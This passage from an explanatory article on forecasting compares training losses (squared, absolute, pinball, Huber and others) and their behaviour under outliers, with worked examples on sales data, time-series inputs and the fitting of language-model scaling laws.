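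c_o · max(a − D, 0) + c_u · max(D − a, 0).

Ordering slightly more adds c_o per unit if demand turns out to be below a, and saves c_u per unit if it is above. The two effects balance when the probability of demand at or below a is

q = c_u / (c_o + c_u).

The best order is therefore the q quantile of demand. If a lost sale costs three times as much as a leftover unit, q is 75%. For lognormal demand with a median of 100 and σ = 1, the best order is then 196 units, while the mean is 165. The mean is the 69% quantile of this distribution, so it is the best order only if a lost sale costs about 2.2 times as much as a leftover unit. *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* (2020) calls it "fundamentally inconsistent" to forecast mean demand and then order that amount.

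In the sparse-demand example, the best order for a single day is 5 if a lost sale costs more than 1.5 times as much as a leftover, and 0 if it costs less than that. Ordering the mean of 2 is never the cheapest choice, but 2 is still the right daily figure for estimating sales over a year.

High quantiles are less robust than the median. The earlier formula for the contaminated median also applies to them. If the false records are far too high, the stored q quantile is the q/(1 − ε) quantile of the correct records. With 5% contamination, the median in the lognormal example rises from 100 to 107, but the 90% quantile rises from 360 to 505. Once the share of false records exceeds 10%, the stored 90% quantile can take any value.

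Sales records cause an error in the other direction, because sales cannot exceed the stock available. If the shop always stocked more than the median demand, the median of its sales is still the median of demand, but the mean and the high quantiles are too low. Kumar and Mouchtaki show that more records of the same kind cannot fully solve this, since none of them include demand above the usual stock level. A few deliberately large orders help considerably. In their example with 50 records, replacing five with records from days of ample stock reduced a standard correction method's worst-case extra cost, compared with the best possible order, by about 61%.

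### Matching the target to the use

Rostami-Tabar recommends starting with how the forecast will be used, then working out which functional that use requires, such as the mean or median, and only then choosing an error measure and a model.

| Use of the forecast | Target | Simplest consistent score |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, budgets, expected costs or revenue | Mean | Squared error |
| A typical case, or a decision with equal linear costs in both directions | Median | Absolute error |
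| Stock or capacity with unequal linear costs | The c_u/(c_o + c_u) quantile | Pinball loss |

Insurance pricing should use the mean, because premiums have to cover the total of all claims, including the rare large ones. An insurer can also add up expected claims to get the expected cost of a whole portfolio. The median is better for a traveller who wants to know how long a journey usually takes. If the actual loss from an error is known and is neither squared nor absolute error, Fissler and colleagues advise using that loss function directly to compare models.

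Some researchers question whether matching the training loss to the error metric matters much. Fildes and Makridakis argued in *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) that it is impractical because a single forecast has many uses, and they saw little evidence that it would change how methods compare. More recently, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reported a large empirical study in which forecasting methods ranked much the same under different error measures.

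This evidence is a good reason not to worry about the metric when choosing between broadly different methods on fairly symmetric data. It doesn't show how high the forecast should be, because two methods can keep the same ranking under every metric while both fall 39% short of the mean. When a forecast has several uses, the forecaster can publish a mean for budgeting and a quantile for setting stock levels, or publish the full distribution, which Gneiting considers the ideal.

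### Keeping the mean as the target on noisy records

A forecaster who needs a mean but distrusts the records has several options, each of which relies on an assumption. The simplest is to clean the records and train on squared error, which assumes that the forecaster can find the large recording errors without deleting real extremes.

If the noise around the forecast is symmetric, a robust loss still targets the mean. *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression* (2020) lists symmetric noise among the conditions under which the Huber loss recovers the conditional mean. The correct outcomes must be distributed symmetrically as well as the errors, so the assumption fails for most sales data.

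For skewed data, *Adaptive Huber Regression* (Sun, Zhou and Fan, 2017) proposes raising the threshold δ, beyond which the Huber loss becomes linear, as the number of records grows. A larger threshold brings the target closer to the mean, and the paper proves that the remaining bias is at most proportional to 1/δ if the noise has a finite variance. However, the method is designed for correct records with heavy tails, which the paper distinguishes from contamination by a fixed share of false records. The table shows why the distinction matters, using a lognormal quantity with a median of 1, σ = 1 and a true mean of 1.65.

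| Huber threshold δ | Best constant forecast, correct records | With 5% of records false and far too high |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (absolute error) | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 2.14 |
| Unlimited (squared error) | 1.65 | No upper limit |

A threshold of 10 nearly removes the bias when all the records are correct, but at that threshold the false records raise the forecast by a third. With a threshold of 3, the contaminated forecast of 1.61 is close to the true mean only because the false records happen to offset the downward bias. If the false records had been too low, they would have increased the bias.

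Another option is to fit a model robustly and then adjust its forecasts to estimate the mean. Forecasters often train on the logarithm of sales, which reduces the weight of large values. Converting such forecasts back to the original units usually produces medians, according to the documentation of fable, a forecasting package for R. Fable's correction adds half the forecast variance times the second derivative of the back-transformation. For logarithms, this multiplies the forecast by 1 + σ²/2, where σ² is the forecast variance on the log scale. When σ = 1, the multiplier is 1.5, which is close to but below the exact lognormal factor of 1.65.

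At Amazon, More found that several kinds of model trained on log sales persistently under-forecast. Multiplying the forecasts by the average of e^residual, where the residual is the error on the log scale, reduced the bias by up to half. He then estimated a separate factor for each range of predicted sales. For one tree-based model, the factor rose from 1.02 for the smallest predictions to 1.69 for the largest. This approach assumes that factors learned from past data will hold in future, and some ranges had few records for estimating them.

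The correction can also undo the robust fit's protection. For a constant forecast, multiplying by the average of e^residual gives exactly the ordinary mean of the stored records, including the false ones. If one randomly chosen record in a hundred has an extra zero, the corrected forecast is 9% too high on average, as it would be with squared error. The factor should therefore come from checked records. Alternatively, the forecaster can assume a lognormal distribution and estimate σ robustly, for example from the scaled MAD of the log residuals. The forecast is then sensitive to the assumed shape and to σ. Estimating σ as 1.1 instead of 1 raises the forecast by 11%.

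More also tested Tweedie losses, which are designed for positive data with long tails, on untransformed sales. They performed far better than squared error and, in some regions, better than the corrected log models. Tweedie losses are Bregman functions, so they keep the mean as the target. They give less weight to errors on items with high predicted sales, which stops best-selling products from dominating the fit. Within any one item, though, a false record still affects the forecast in proportion to its distance from the predicted value.

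## Choosing the training loss

The statistic being forecast, such as a mean or a quantile, narrows the choice of training loss but does not always settle it. A forecaster who needs the mean of a skewed quantity has to use squared error or another Bregman function, and one who needs the 90% quantile would normally use the pinball loss. But when outcomes are roughly symmetric, or when a median will do, several losses lead to nearly the same forecast. The choice then depends on how far one false record can move the fit, how much precision is lost when every record is correct, and how reliably software can find the minimum.

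### The pull of a single record

Let e = y − ŷ be the error of a forecast ŷ for the record y, so that e is positive when the forecast is too low. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes the parameters θ in small steps that lower the average loss. One record's contribution to a step is proportional to

ψ(e) · ∂ŷ/∂θ,

where ψ(e) is the derivative of the loss with respect to e. In a linear model, ∂ŷ/∂θ is simply the record's inputs x. Noel, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers*, therefore write the update of the weights w as w ← w + η ψ(e) x, where η is the learning rate. The loss limits only ψ(e). A record with extreme inputs can still have a large effect, which is the subject of the next section.

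The table gives ψ for the common losses and some less common ones. The fourth column shows how hard the mistyped 140 in the earlier records 10, 11, 12, 13 and 140 pulls on a constant forecast of 12. The forecaster chooses the thresholds δ, s and c, which are all assumed here to be far below the error of 128.

| Loss | Formula | Derivative ψ(e) | Pull of the 140 | Estimates on skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
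| Squared error | e²/2 | e | 128 | Mean |
| Absolute error | ∣e∣ | 1 or −1 | 1 | Median |
| Pinball, level q | q·e if e ≥ 0, (q − 1)·e if e < 0 | q or q − 1 | q | q quantile |
| Huber | e²/2 if ∣e∣ ≤ δ, δ(∣e∣ − δ/2) beyond | e, capped at δ and −δ | δ | Usually between median and mean |
| Log-cosh | log(cosh e) | tanh e | 1 | Usually between median and mean |
| Square-root | √(e² + s²) | e/√(e² + s²) | 1 | Close to the median if s is small |
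| Smooth absolute error | e·tanh(e/s) | tanh(e/s) + (e/s)(1 − tanh²(e/s)) | 1 | Close to the median if s is small |
| Tukey's biweight | (c²/6)(1 − (1 − e²/c²)³) if ∣e∣ ≤ c, c²/6 beyond | e(1 − e²/c²)² if ∣e∣ ≤ c, 0 beyond | 0 | Depends on c |

With squared error, the other four records together pull the forecast down by only 2, far too little to offset the upward pull of 140. With absolute error, the pulls cancel when the forecast is 12.

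### How the losses behave in optimisation

Squared error is the easiest loss to minimise. For a linear model, the best coefficients can be found by solving a set of linear equations. For other models, the gradient shrinks along with the errors, so gradient descent takes smaller steps as it approaches a good fit.

The derivative of absolute error is 1 or −1 however small the error is, and Noel and colleagues warn that this makes the fit oscillate around the minimum. With a single record of 12, a starting forecast of 11.8 and steps of 0.5, the forecast alternates between 11.8 and 12.3 forever. Reducing the learning rate during training solves the problem, and linear programming finds an exact minimum for linear models. The pinball loss also has a kink at zero error. At the 95% level, its slope is 19 times as steep for a record above the forecast as for one below, so the fit depends heavily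 on the few records near the top. Even so, Chi and colleagues point out that modern computers have made fitting quantiles routine.

The Huber, log-cosh and square-root losses smooth out the absolute error's kink at zero. Their gradients shrink near the minimum, as with squared error, but stay bounded for large errors. Log-cosh and the square-root loss suit Newton's method and other algorithms that use second derivatives, because their second derivatives are continuous, while that of the Huber loss jumps at δ. All three losses are convex, so any local minimum found when training a linear model is also a global minimum.

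The smooth absolute error that Noel and colleagues propose is not convex, because its derivative rises to 1.2 at an error of 1.2s and then falls back towards 1. Its average over several records can therefore have more than one minimum. With s = 1 and two records, 0 and 10, the average loss has minima near 0.64 and 9.36. Noel and colleagues argue that the loss adds no local minima because it always decreases as the error approaches zero, but this reasoning only works for a single record. Decreasing s brings the loss closer to absolute error, although the text of their paper recommends increasing s.

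### The price on clean data

A loss that limits the pull of large errors also discards some information when those errors are genuine. For symmetric errors and a large number n of records, the variance of the fitted constant is

E[ψ(e)²] / (n · E[ψ′(e)]²).

For absolute error, this becomes 1/(4nf²), where f is the density of the errors at their median. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, f is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the variance is 1.57σ²/n for the median and σ²/n for the mean. Dividing the mean's variance by the median's gives 2/π, the 64% efficiency quoted earlier. Laplace errors have a sharp peak and exponential tails. If their scale is b, f is 1/(2b), and the variance is b²/n for the median and 2b²/n for the mean, so the median is twice as efficient.

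The Huber loss covers the range between these two estimates. The table gives its efficiency relative to squared error. In the last column, one record in ten comes from a normal distribution with the same centre but five times the spread.

| Huber threshold δ, in standard deviations of the correct errors | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Normal errors, 10% with five times the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
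| Near 0 (absolute error) | 0.64 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.62 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 2.44 |
| 1.345 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 2.48 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 2.35 |
| Unlimited (squared error) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the errors are normal, Huber loss with the conventional threshold of 1.345 standard deviations is about as precise as squared error with 5% fewer records. In the contaminated case, where some errors are outliers, it does better than both absolute and squared error. Any threshold between 1 and 2 standard deviations works almost as well.

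The same ratios apply to the coefficients of a linear model whose errors are symmetric and unrelated to the inputs. They describe only the random error in the fitted parameters, which is often a small part of the forecast error. If a forecaster estimates a constant from 100 normal records with a standard deviation of 10, the expected RMSE for the next outcome is 10.05 with the mean and 10.08 with the median. The difference is larger when a model has many parameters and few records. On skewed data, the shift in target described in the previous section usually matters more than the loss of precision.

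### Setting δ from the noise scale

The Huber loss threshold has to be proportional to the scale of the ordinary errors, estimated robustly. One way is to fit the model with absolute error, compute its errors on held-out records, and multiply their scaled MAD by 1.345. Training errors also work for a simple model, but a flexible model's training errors are too small.

For the five stored records, the scaled MAD is 1.48, so δ is 2.0 and the Huber forecast is 12.0. Using their inflated standard deviation of 57.5 instead would raise δ to 77 and the forecast to 30.8, removing most of the protection against outliers.

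Meyer (2019), in *An Alternative Probabilistic Interpretation of the Huber Loss*, looks for a more intuitive meaning of δ. In the standard interpretation, minimising squared error gives the most likely parameters when the noise is normal, and minimising absolute error gives them when the noise is Laplace. The Huber loss corresponds to noise whose density has a normal middle and exponential tails, which Meyer considers too awkward to guide the choice of δ. He instead uses two Laplace distributions for the unknown true value, one centred on the recorded value and the other on the forecast. Minimising the Huber loss then minimises an upper bound on the mismatch between the two distributions, and δ is the scale of the uncertainty in the recorded value.

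To test this, Meyer fitted polynomials to 10,000 simulated points with Laplace, logistic or Cauchy noise and searched for the δ that gave the smallest error on noise-free test points. The best δ rose almost in proportion to the scale of the noise for all three types of noise. This proportionality follows when the model is linear in its parameters, because doubling both the noise and δ doubles every estimation error. The experiment supports scaling δ with the noise, but the right multiple depends on the shape of the noise distribution.

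δ is in the units of the training data, so rescaling the data changes what δ means. Meyer's example is Faster R-CNN, a program that finds objects in images. Its published description uses a δ of 1 after dividing positions by the width of a reference box, which implies that human annotators misplace an object's centre by about the full width of that box. The released code rescales the targets differently, and its settings imply a more plausible error of a ninth or a tenth of the width. Forecasters face the same problem when they train one model on many series. With a δ of 20 units, the loss is effectively squared error for a shop that sells 5 items a day and close to absolute error for one that sells 5,000. Dividing each series by a robust measure of its own scale, or training on logarithms, makes a common δ meaningful.

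### Two recent comparisons

Chi and colleagues compare pinball loss and quadratic loss for forecasting the monthly change in US unemployment from 130 economic and financial series. They retrain the model every month on all the data since 1960, so the extraordinary jump in unemployment in spring 2020 remains in the training data. They report that after the outbreak of COVID-19, forecasts trained on pinball loss remained stable and plausible, while those trained on quadratic loss became erratic.

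The evidence for this is a graph without error figures, and the loss may not be the only cause. The quadratic forecast is labelled OLS (ordinary least squares), which normally puts no penalty on large coefficients. The median forecasts come from a penalised model, and the penalty made a large difference in the paper's other results. With the best amount of penalty, the median forecasts had a pinball loss 6% below that of a constant forecast on test data from 2000 onwards, but with no penalty their loss was 50% above it. A fair test of the loss would apply the same penalty to both models.

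Noel and colleagues tested smooth losses on regression problems instead of forecasts. They first fitted a line to 1,000 points scattered around y = 2x + 3 and 500 outliers clustered near x = 6 and y = −10, where the true line is at 15. The fitted intercept was off by 204% with squared error, 94% with the Huber loss, 84% with log-cosh, 79% with the square-root loss and 21% with smooth absolute error. They proposed the last two losses and attribute their robustness to their closeness to absolute error. However, they did not test absolute error, and the square-root loss, which can be made as close to it as desired, did little better than log-cosh. Smooth absolute error more likely succeeded because its derivative has a hump, so errors slightly larger than the ordinary noise pull on the fit more than the outliers do.

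They then trained neural networks on four public datasets after corrupting 20% or 30% of the training targets. The table gives the MAE on test data, averaged over 30 or 50 runs.

| Training loss | Locating digits in images | House prices | Concrete strength | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.072 | 0.178 | 0.213 | 0.182 |
| Huber | 0.075 | 0.170 | 0.238 | 0.170 |
| Log-cosh | 0.072 | 0.170 | 0.189 | 0.159 |
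| Smooth absolute error | 0.070 | 0.170 | 0.186 | 0.150 |
| Square-root | 0.060 | 0.169 | 0.184 | 0.134 |

The square-root loss has the lowest error on all four datasets, though only barely on house prices, and the Huber loss is worse than squared error on two of them. The thresholds may explain much of this. Rescaling put the last three datasets between 0 and 1, so nearly all errors on them are smaller than 1. Noel and colleagues plot the loss functions with a δ of 0.5 and an s of 0.1 for the square-root loss, and they use an s of 1 or 2 for smooth absolute error. If they trained with the same values, only the square-root loss would resemble absolute error on data of this size. The others would be close to squared error, and the Huber loss's poor results would have little to do with outliers. The experiment is better evidence for matching the threshold to the data than for any particular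 formula.

### Losses that ignore large errors

The Huber loss limits the influence of a distant record but never removes it. Losses such as Tukey's biweight reduce that influence to zero beyond a cutoff c, so a gross error beyond c affects the fit no more than if the record were deleted. Setting c to 4.685 standard deviations gives 95% efficiency relative to squared error on normal data. In the five-record example, estimating the standard deviation with the scaled MAD gives a c of 6.9, and the fitted constant is 11.5, the mean of the four correct records.

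The drawback is that the average loss is no longer convex. In the same example, 140 is also a local minimum, because a forecast of 140 fits one record perfectly and is too far from the others for them to affect the gradient. The loss is flat between the two groups. A search that starts from the mean, 37.2, would not move, because every record is more than 6.9 away. An absolute-error or Huber fit is a better starting point.

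Least median of squares, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1984, chooses the parameters that minimise the median of the squared errors, so the loss ignores how far the larger errors exceed the median. With an odd number of records, this is the same as minimising the median absolute error (MdAE), since squaring does not change the order of the absolute errors. The method's breakdown point is close to one half, even in regression where some input values are wrong.

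The constant forecast with the lowest MdAE is the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains at least half of the records, which means three out of five in the example. Both 10 to 12 and 11 to 13 qualify, so forecasts of 11 and 12 each have an MdAE of 1, while 11.5 has an MdAE of 1.5. On skewed data, the best constant forecast lies towards the most crowded part of the distribution. For a lognormal quantity with a median of 1 and σ = 1, it is 0.59, well below the median and the mean of 1.65. It is also imprecise, because its random error shrinks with the cube root of the number of records instead of the square root. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many records instead of four times as many.

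Ikeda, Nomura and Hamano (2026), in *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression*, used the MdAE as the fitting objective in a search for formulas that describe a dataset. Even for a straight line, they found several separate regions of coefficient values with low MdAE, with different records as outliers in each. They therefore tuned the coefficients with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many candidates and does not need gradients.

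The main test used 20 exact points from each of four known formulas, plus either 5 or 20 points with normally distributed noise. The search ran ten times with each loss, and the results were scored on the exact points. MAE and MdAE both did better than MSE. MAE did as well as MdAE or better with 5 noisy points, but the order reversed with 20, when half the data was noisy. The noise was symmetric, which suits MAE, so MdAE might gain an advantage with fewer noisy points if the errors were one-sided.

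Another experiment by Ikeda and colleagues shows that a forecaster who ignores half of the records could miss a real pattern. They simulated demand for a product from two kinds of customers. One kind bought steadily less as the price rose, and the other stopped buying abruptly around a certain price. A formula that describes only one group can achieve a low MdAE, even though the other group's records are all correct. They therefore keep many formulas that fit different parts of the data and let someone who knows the subject choose among them.

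For most forecasting work, the Huber loss with a threshold based on the noise is a safer default than the biweight or the MdAE. Losses that ignore large errors make sense when gross errors are common and the forecaster can run the optimization from several starting points.

### A worked case: predicting the loss of language models

AI developers use scaling laws to predict how good a large language model will be before they pay to train it. The quantity they forecast is also called a loss. It measures how badly the finished model predicts text, and "test loss" below always refers to it. The records are the test losses of smaller models, and the usual formula is

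L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. The constant E is the test loss that would remain with unlimited size and data.

The best-known version comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models. One of the study's three analyses estimated the five constants by minimising the Huber loss of the log residuals, log L(N, D) − log(recorded test loss), with δ = 0.001. A log residual of 0.001 is a miss of about 0.1%, and most misses are larger, so the fit is close to median regression. A run whose test loss is 70% above the curve has a log residual of size 0.53. Squared error would give that run 53 times as much pull on the fit as a run that misses by 1%, while this Huber loss gives both the same pull.

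In *Theoretical Foundations of Scaling Law in Familial Models*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the same δ and explain that training runs sometimes have temporary spikes in their loss, which squared error would weight heavily. They report, without giving figures, that a larger δ led to poor predictions for bigger models held out of the fit and that a smaller one made little difference.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the 2022 fit from data they read off a published graph. Their estimates differed substantially from the originals.

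| Estimate | 2022 fit | Replication, 240 runs | Replication, with five outliers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.89 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 12,530 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.452 |
| β/(α + β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.512 |

The main cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. In theory the same parameters minimise both, but optimisation software stops when further improvements look negligible. With δ = 0.001, a prediction error of 1% on one run gives a Huber loss of only 0.0000095. Over 240 such runs, the sum is 0.0023 but the average is still 0.0000095, so the software stopped before it reached the minimum. The published article also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself raises the data term B/D^β by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

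Early stopping also made the stated uncertainty too small. The ratio β/(α + β) determines how fast the best model size grows with the computing budget. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for it, based on refitting the law to random resamples of the data. Each refit stopped close to where it had started, so the results appeared to agree. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times as wide and calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs. The 2022 constants also imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected fit implies about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other analyses and with the model they trained.

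The replication was still sensitive to outliers despite its robust loss. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with very little training data for their model size, some with test losses up to 70% higher than comparable runs. These runs make up only 2% of the data, yet adding them back moves β from 0.366 to 0.452, a change of about four times the standard error of the first estimate. The Huber loss limits ψ(e), but the term B/D^β changes most where D is small relative to N, so these five runs affect β unusually strongly. They may also be accurate measurements under conditions that the formula describes poorly.

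Besiroglu and colleagues note that their main conclusions hold with or without the five runs, and β/(α + β) hardly changes. Predictions far beyond the data are less stable. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the replication predicts a test loss of about 2.53 either way. For a trillion parameters at the same ratio, it predicts 1.88 without the five runs and 1.94 with them. The curves are so flat at this scale that the version without the runs predicts a loss of 1.94 with only a few percent of the computing power the other version requires.

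### What a robust loss can do for extrapolation

Even with the same records and the same loss, constants that fit the data equally well may give different extrapolations. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applied the standard Chinchilla procedure to four published sets of training runs, starting the optimiser from 3,125 combinations of constants. It then searched for other constants that fitted the training runs at least as well and compared the predictions at up to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data. The predicted computing power needed to reach a given test loss differed 14-fold to 146-fold between fits, depending on the dataset. The true ranges may be wider, because the extreme fits came from a local search, which can miss more extreme ones.

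Some of this spread comes from imperfect optimisation. To measure how much, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed an algorithm that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. They rewrite the formula so that the predicted test loss rises with every constant. The algorithm searches boxes, each of which sets a range for every constant. Setting all the constants to their lowest values in a box gives the lowest prediction for each run, and setting them all to their highest gives the highest. If a run's recorded test loss lies outside that range of predictions, the error for any constants in the box is at least the distance from the recorded loss to the range. Combining these minimum errors across runs gives a lower limit on the fitting loss in the box. The algorithm discards boxes whose limit is higher than the loss of the best fit found so far and splits the rest into smaller ones.

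The standard fits had a fitting loss 2% to 180% above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the Huber losses and used the optimiser's default settings, so the early stopping that spoiled the 2022 fit may partly explain these gaps. Better optimisation would narrow the ranges but would not always remove them. In a simulated example, two fits with losses provably within 1% of the minimum still differed 75-fold in the computing power they implied. Differences in fit this small are not evidence for either curve. If log residuals follow a Laplace distribution, a standard 5% test with 240 runs can rule out a five-constant fit only when its average absolute error is at least about 2.3% above the minimum.

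The ambiguity arises mostly because the smaller runs contain little information about how the curve flattens at larger scales, so switching to squared error would not resolve it. If the log residuals were normal, near-median fitting would make the standard errors of the constants about 25% larger than squared error would, which is minor compared with a 14-fold range.

The formula can matter more than the loss. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, refitted the Chinchilla formula with the improved procedure from the replication. The formula described the original data well when they fitted it to all the runs, but its accuracy deteriorated when they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute and predicted others with up to 50 times as much. Their alternative formula, which also accounts for batch size, predicted better in their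 own experiments at up to 1,000 times the compute, although they fitted it with squared error on the logarithms. Because they changed both the formula and the loss, the comparison does not show that squared error is better, but it does show that good extrapolation does not require a robust loss.

A robust loss keeps a run with a temporary spike or a mistyped result from bending the curve, provided the run's inputs are not extreme. It cannot supply missing information about larger scales, and it may discard some of the information the data contain. The first sign that the formula is wrong may be that the few largest runs depart from the curve, but a near-median fit gives those runs no more influence when they miss by 5% than when they miss by 0.5%. Forecasters should therefore check the largest runs' errors separately and test the formula by predicting those runs from the smaller ones. They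 should also tighten the optimiser's stopping rule and report the range of predictions from fits nearly as good as the best. If that range is too wide for the decision, a few more runs at a larger scale will help more than another loss function.

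## Protecting the model when outliers are also in its inputs

A robust loss limits how much a false target can affect a model's parameters. In ordinary regression that may be enough, because the inputs often come from a separate source, such as the floor areas in a model of house prices. But a time-series model usually predicts each record from the ones before it, so a false record also becomes an input to later predictions. As an input, it can distort the parameters during training and, if it is recent, the forecast itself.

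### How one false record spreads

Suppose a shop's daily sales are 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, and someone types the 14 as 140. A model that forecasts each day from the previous two has six training examples:

| Target | Inputs | False part |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11, 10 | None |
| 13 | 12, 11 | None |
| 140 | 13, 12 | Target |
| 15 | 140, 13 | Input |
| 16 | 15, 140 | Input |
| 17 | 16, 15 | None |

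The typing error spoils one target and then two sets of inputs. With more lagged inputs, it would spoil more sets, so a small share of false records can affect most training examples. If 1% of hourly records are false at random and a model uses the last 96 hours, 62% of its input windows contain at least one false record.

An outlier in the inputs also distorts the forecasts of a trained model, even if its weights are perfect. If the model gives a weight of 0.6 to the latest record and 0.4 to the one before it, typing 140 instead of 14 raises the next day's forecast by 76 and the following day's by 50.

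### Leverage

A simpler model forecasts each day's sales as b times the previous day's. Write x for the input and y for the target. When the inputs are positive, the sum of absolute errors is

Σ |yᵢ − b xᵢ| = Σ xᵢ |yᵢ/xᵢ − b|.

The best b is therefore a weighted median of the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ, with each ratio weighted by its input. If all the records are correct, b is 1.077 and the forecast for the day after a value of 17 is 18.3. With the typing error, the example with input 140 and target 15 has a ratio of 0.107 and a weight of 140, while the other six weights add up to 77. That example has more than half the total weight, so b is 0.107 and the forecast is 1.8.

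| Training data | Forecast after squared-error training | Forecast after absolute-error training |
|---|---|---|
| All records correct | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 140 as a target only | 41.3 | 18.4 |
| 140 as a target and an input | 4.0 | 1.8 |

With absolute error, the false target has almost no effect on the fit, but the false input still distorts it. Statisticians use the term "leverage" for the power of an extreme input over a fit. A longer series gives limited protection. About 11 ordinary days outweigh an input of 140, but outweighing 1,400 takes more than 100, and a large enough false input can push b close to zero however long the series is. Adding an intercept doesn't solve the problem, because the fitted line then becomes almost flat.

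The Huber loss has the same weakness, because it caps the derivative ψ(e) but not the input that multiplies it. If the search starts from a slope near 1.08, the bad example has an error of 136 and Tukey's biweight can ignore it. The absolute-error fit, usually a good starting point, is a bad one here because a search that starts from its slope of 0.107 stays close to that value.

Leverage may help explain a surprising result in Mahato and Lineesh's *Designing a Robust, Bounded, and Smooth Loss Function for Improved Supervised Learning* (2026). They injected outliers into four whole series, affecting both inputs and targets, and trained neural networks to forecast them. Training on absolute error gave a higher test MAE than training on squared error in 11 of the 16 contaminated cases. On electricity load with 20% outliers, the MAE was 167 after absolute-error training and 122 after squared-error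 training. The results are erratic, though, and on gold prices both networks had about half as much error with 20% outliers as with none. Training on Mahato and Lineesh's own loss, which levels off for large errors, gave the lowest average error on every dataset, but they tuned its three parameters separately for each dataset and outlier level.

### A theorem about absolute error

*RobustTSF* (Cheng, Wen and colleagues, 2024) analyses false targets and false inputs separately. It defines three types of anomaly, each of which alters any given record with a fixed probability ε. A constant anomaly adds the same offset to each affected record, a missing-type anomaly replaces the value with a fixed placeholder, and a Gaussian anomaly adds normally distributed noise with a large spread.

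For constant and missing-type anomalies in the targets, they prove that absolute error leads to the same forecast as clean data would, provided that ε is below 50%. Let q be the forecast, y the true outcome and y′ the false record. If q lies between y and y′, its distances from the two add up to a fixed number D = |y − y′|. The expected loss is then

(1 − ε)|q − y| + ε|q − y′| = (1 − 2ε)|q − y| + εD.

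When ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the forecast that minimises this expression also minimises |q − y|. Moving q outside the interval between y and y′ only increases the loss. Under squared error, the best forecast is instead the weighted average (1 − ε)y + εy′.

The argument assumes that the inputs determine the clean outcome y exactly, so a perfect forecast is possible and more than half of the records equal it. Real outcomes vary around even the best forecast, so some bias remains. Suppose they vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, and 30% of the records are 2 units too high. The forecast that minimizes absolute error is then 0.49 too high, compared with 0.60 under squared error. This is below the median's worst-case limit of 0.57 for this share of outliers, but well above the theorem's guarantee of zero bias.

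Cheng and colleagues prove that both losses lead to the true outcome when the anomalies are Gaussian, because the false records are centred on it. Squared error still does so when outcomes vary, but with less precision.

### What false inputs add

Cheng and colleagues tested the losses on hourly electricity use and road traffic, using a small recurrent neural network that reads 16 records and forecasts the next. They rescaled each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, added anomalies to the training data and measured the MAE on clean test data. They marked missing values with 0 after rescaling, which is the series average and so milder than a zero in the original units.

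On the traffic data, a model trained with absolute error had an MAE of 0.194 with no added anomalies. The MAE rose to 0.206 when 10% of the targets had missing-type anomalies, and to 0.266 when 10% of both the inputs and the targets had them, so most of the increase came from the anomalies in the inputs.

Anomalies also did more harm when they came just before the target. In another test, Cheng and colleagues kept the targets clean and put missing-type anomalies into one part of the input window at a time, at a rate of 20%. The MAE was 0.204 with anomalies at the start of the window, 0.205 in the middle and 0.251 at the end. The contrast was greater on exchange rates, where the MAE was 0.050 for the start and the middle and 0.214 for the end. A forecaster with little time should therefore check the most recent records first.

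### Dropping windows with recent anomalies

The cheapest remedy is to leave the worst windows out of training. RobustTSF, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, first finds a smooth trend s for the stored series z by minimising

Σ |zₜ − sₜ| + λ Σ |sₜ₋₁ − 2sₜ + sₜ₊₁|.

The first sum keeps the trend close to the records, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. Because the first sum uses absolute distances, a single spike barely changes the trend. The method then drops every window whose last record is more than 0.3 standard deviations from the trend, and trains on the rest with absolute error. This took 37 seconds in the timing test, compared with 27 for ordinary training.

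The table gives the test MAE with anomalies in both inputs and targets.

| Training method | Traffic, 30% missing-type | Traffic, 30% Gaussian | Electricity, 30% missing-type | Electricity, 10% Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.446 | 0.292 | 0.305 | 0.192 |
| Absolute error | 0.295 | 0.233 | 0.225 | 0.199 |
| Window filtering without absolute error | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.180 |
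| Both (RobustTSF) | 0.243 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.176 |

Filtering the windows helped more than changing the loss with Gaussian anomalies, but the loss mattered slightly more with missing-type anomalies, where combining the two was clearly best. These figures come from the pass through the training data, out of 30, that did best on the test set, which a forecaster could not know in advance. The order was the same after the final pass, when the errors in the first column were 0.451 with squared-error loss, 0.307 with absolute-error loss and 0.250 with RobustTSF.

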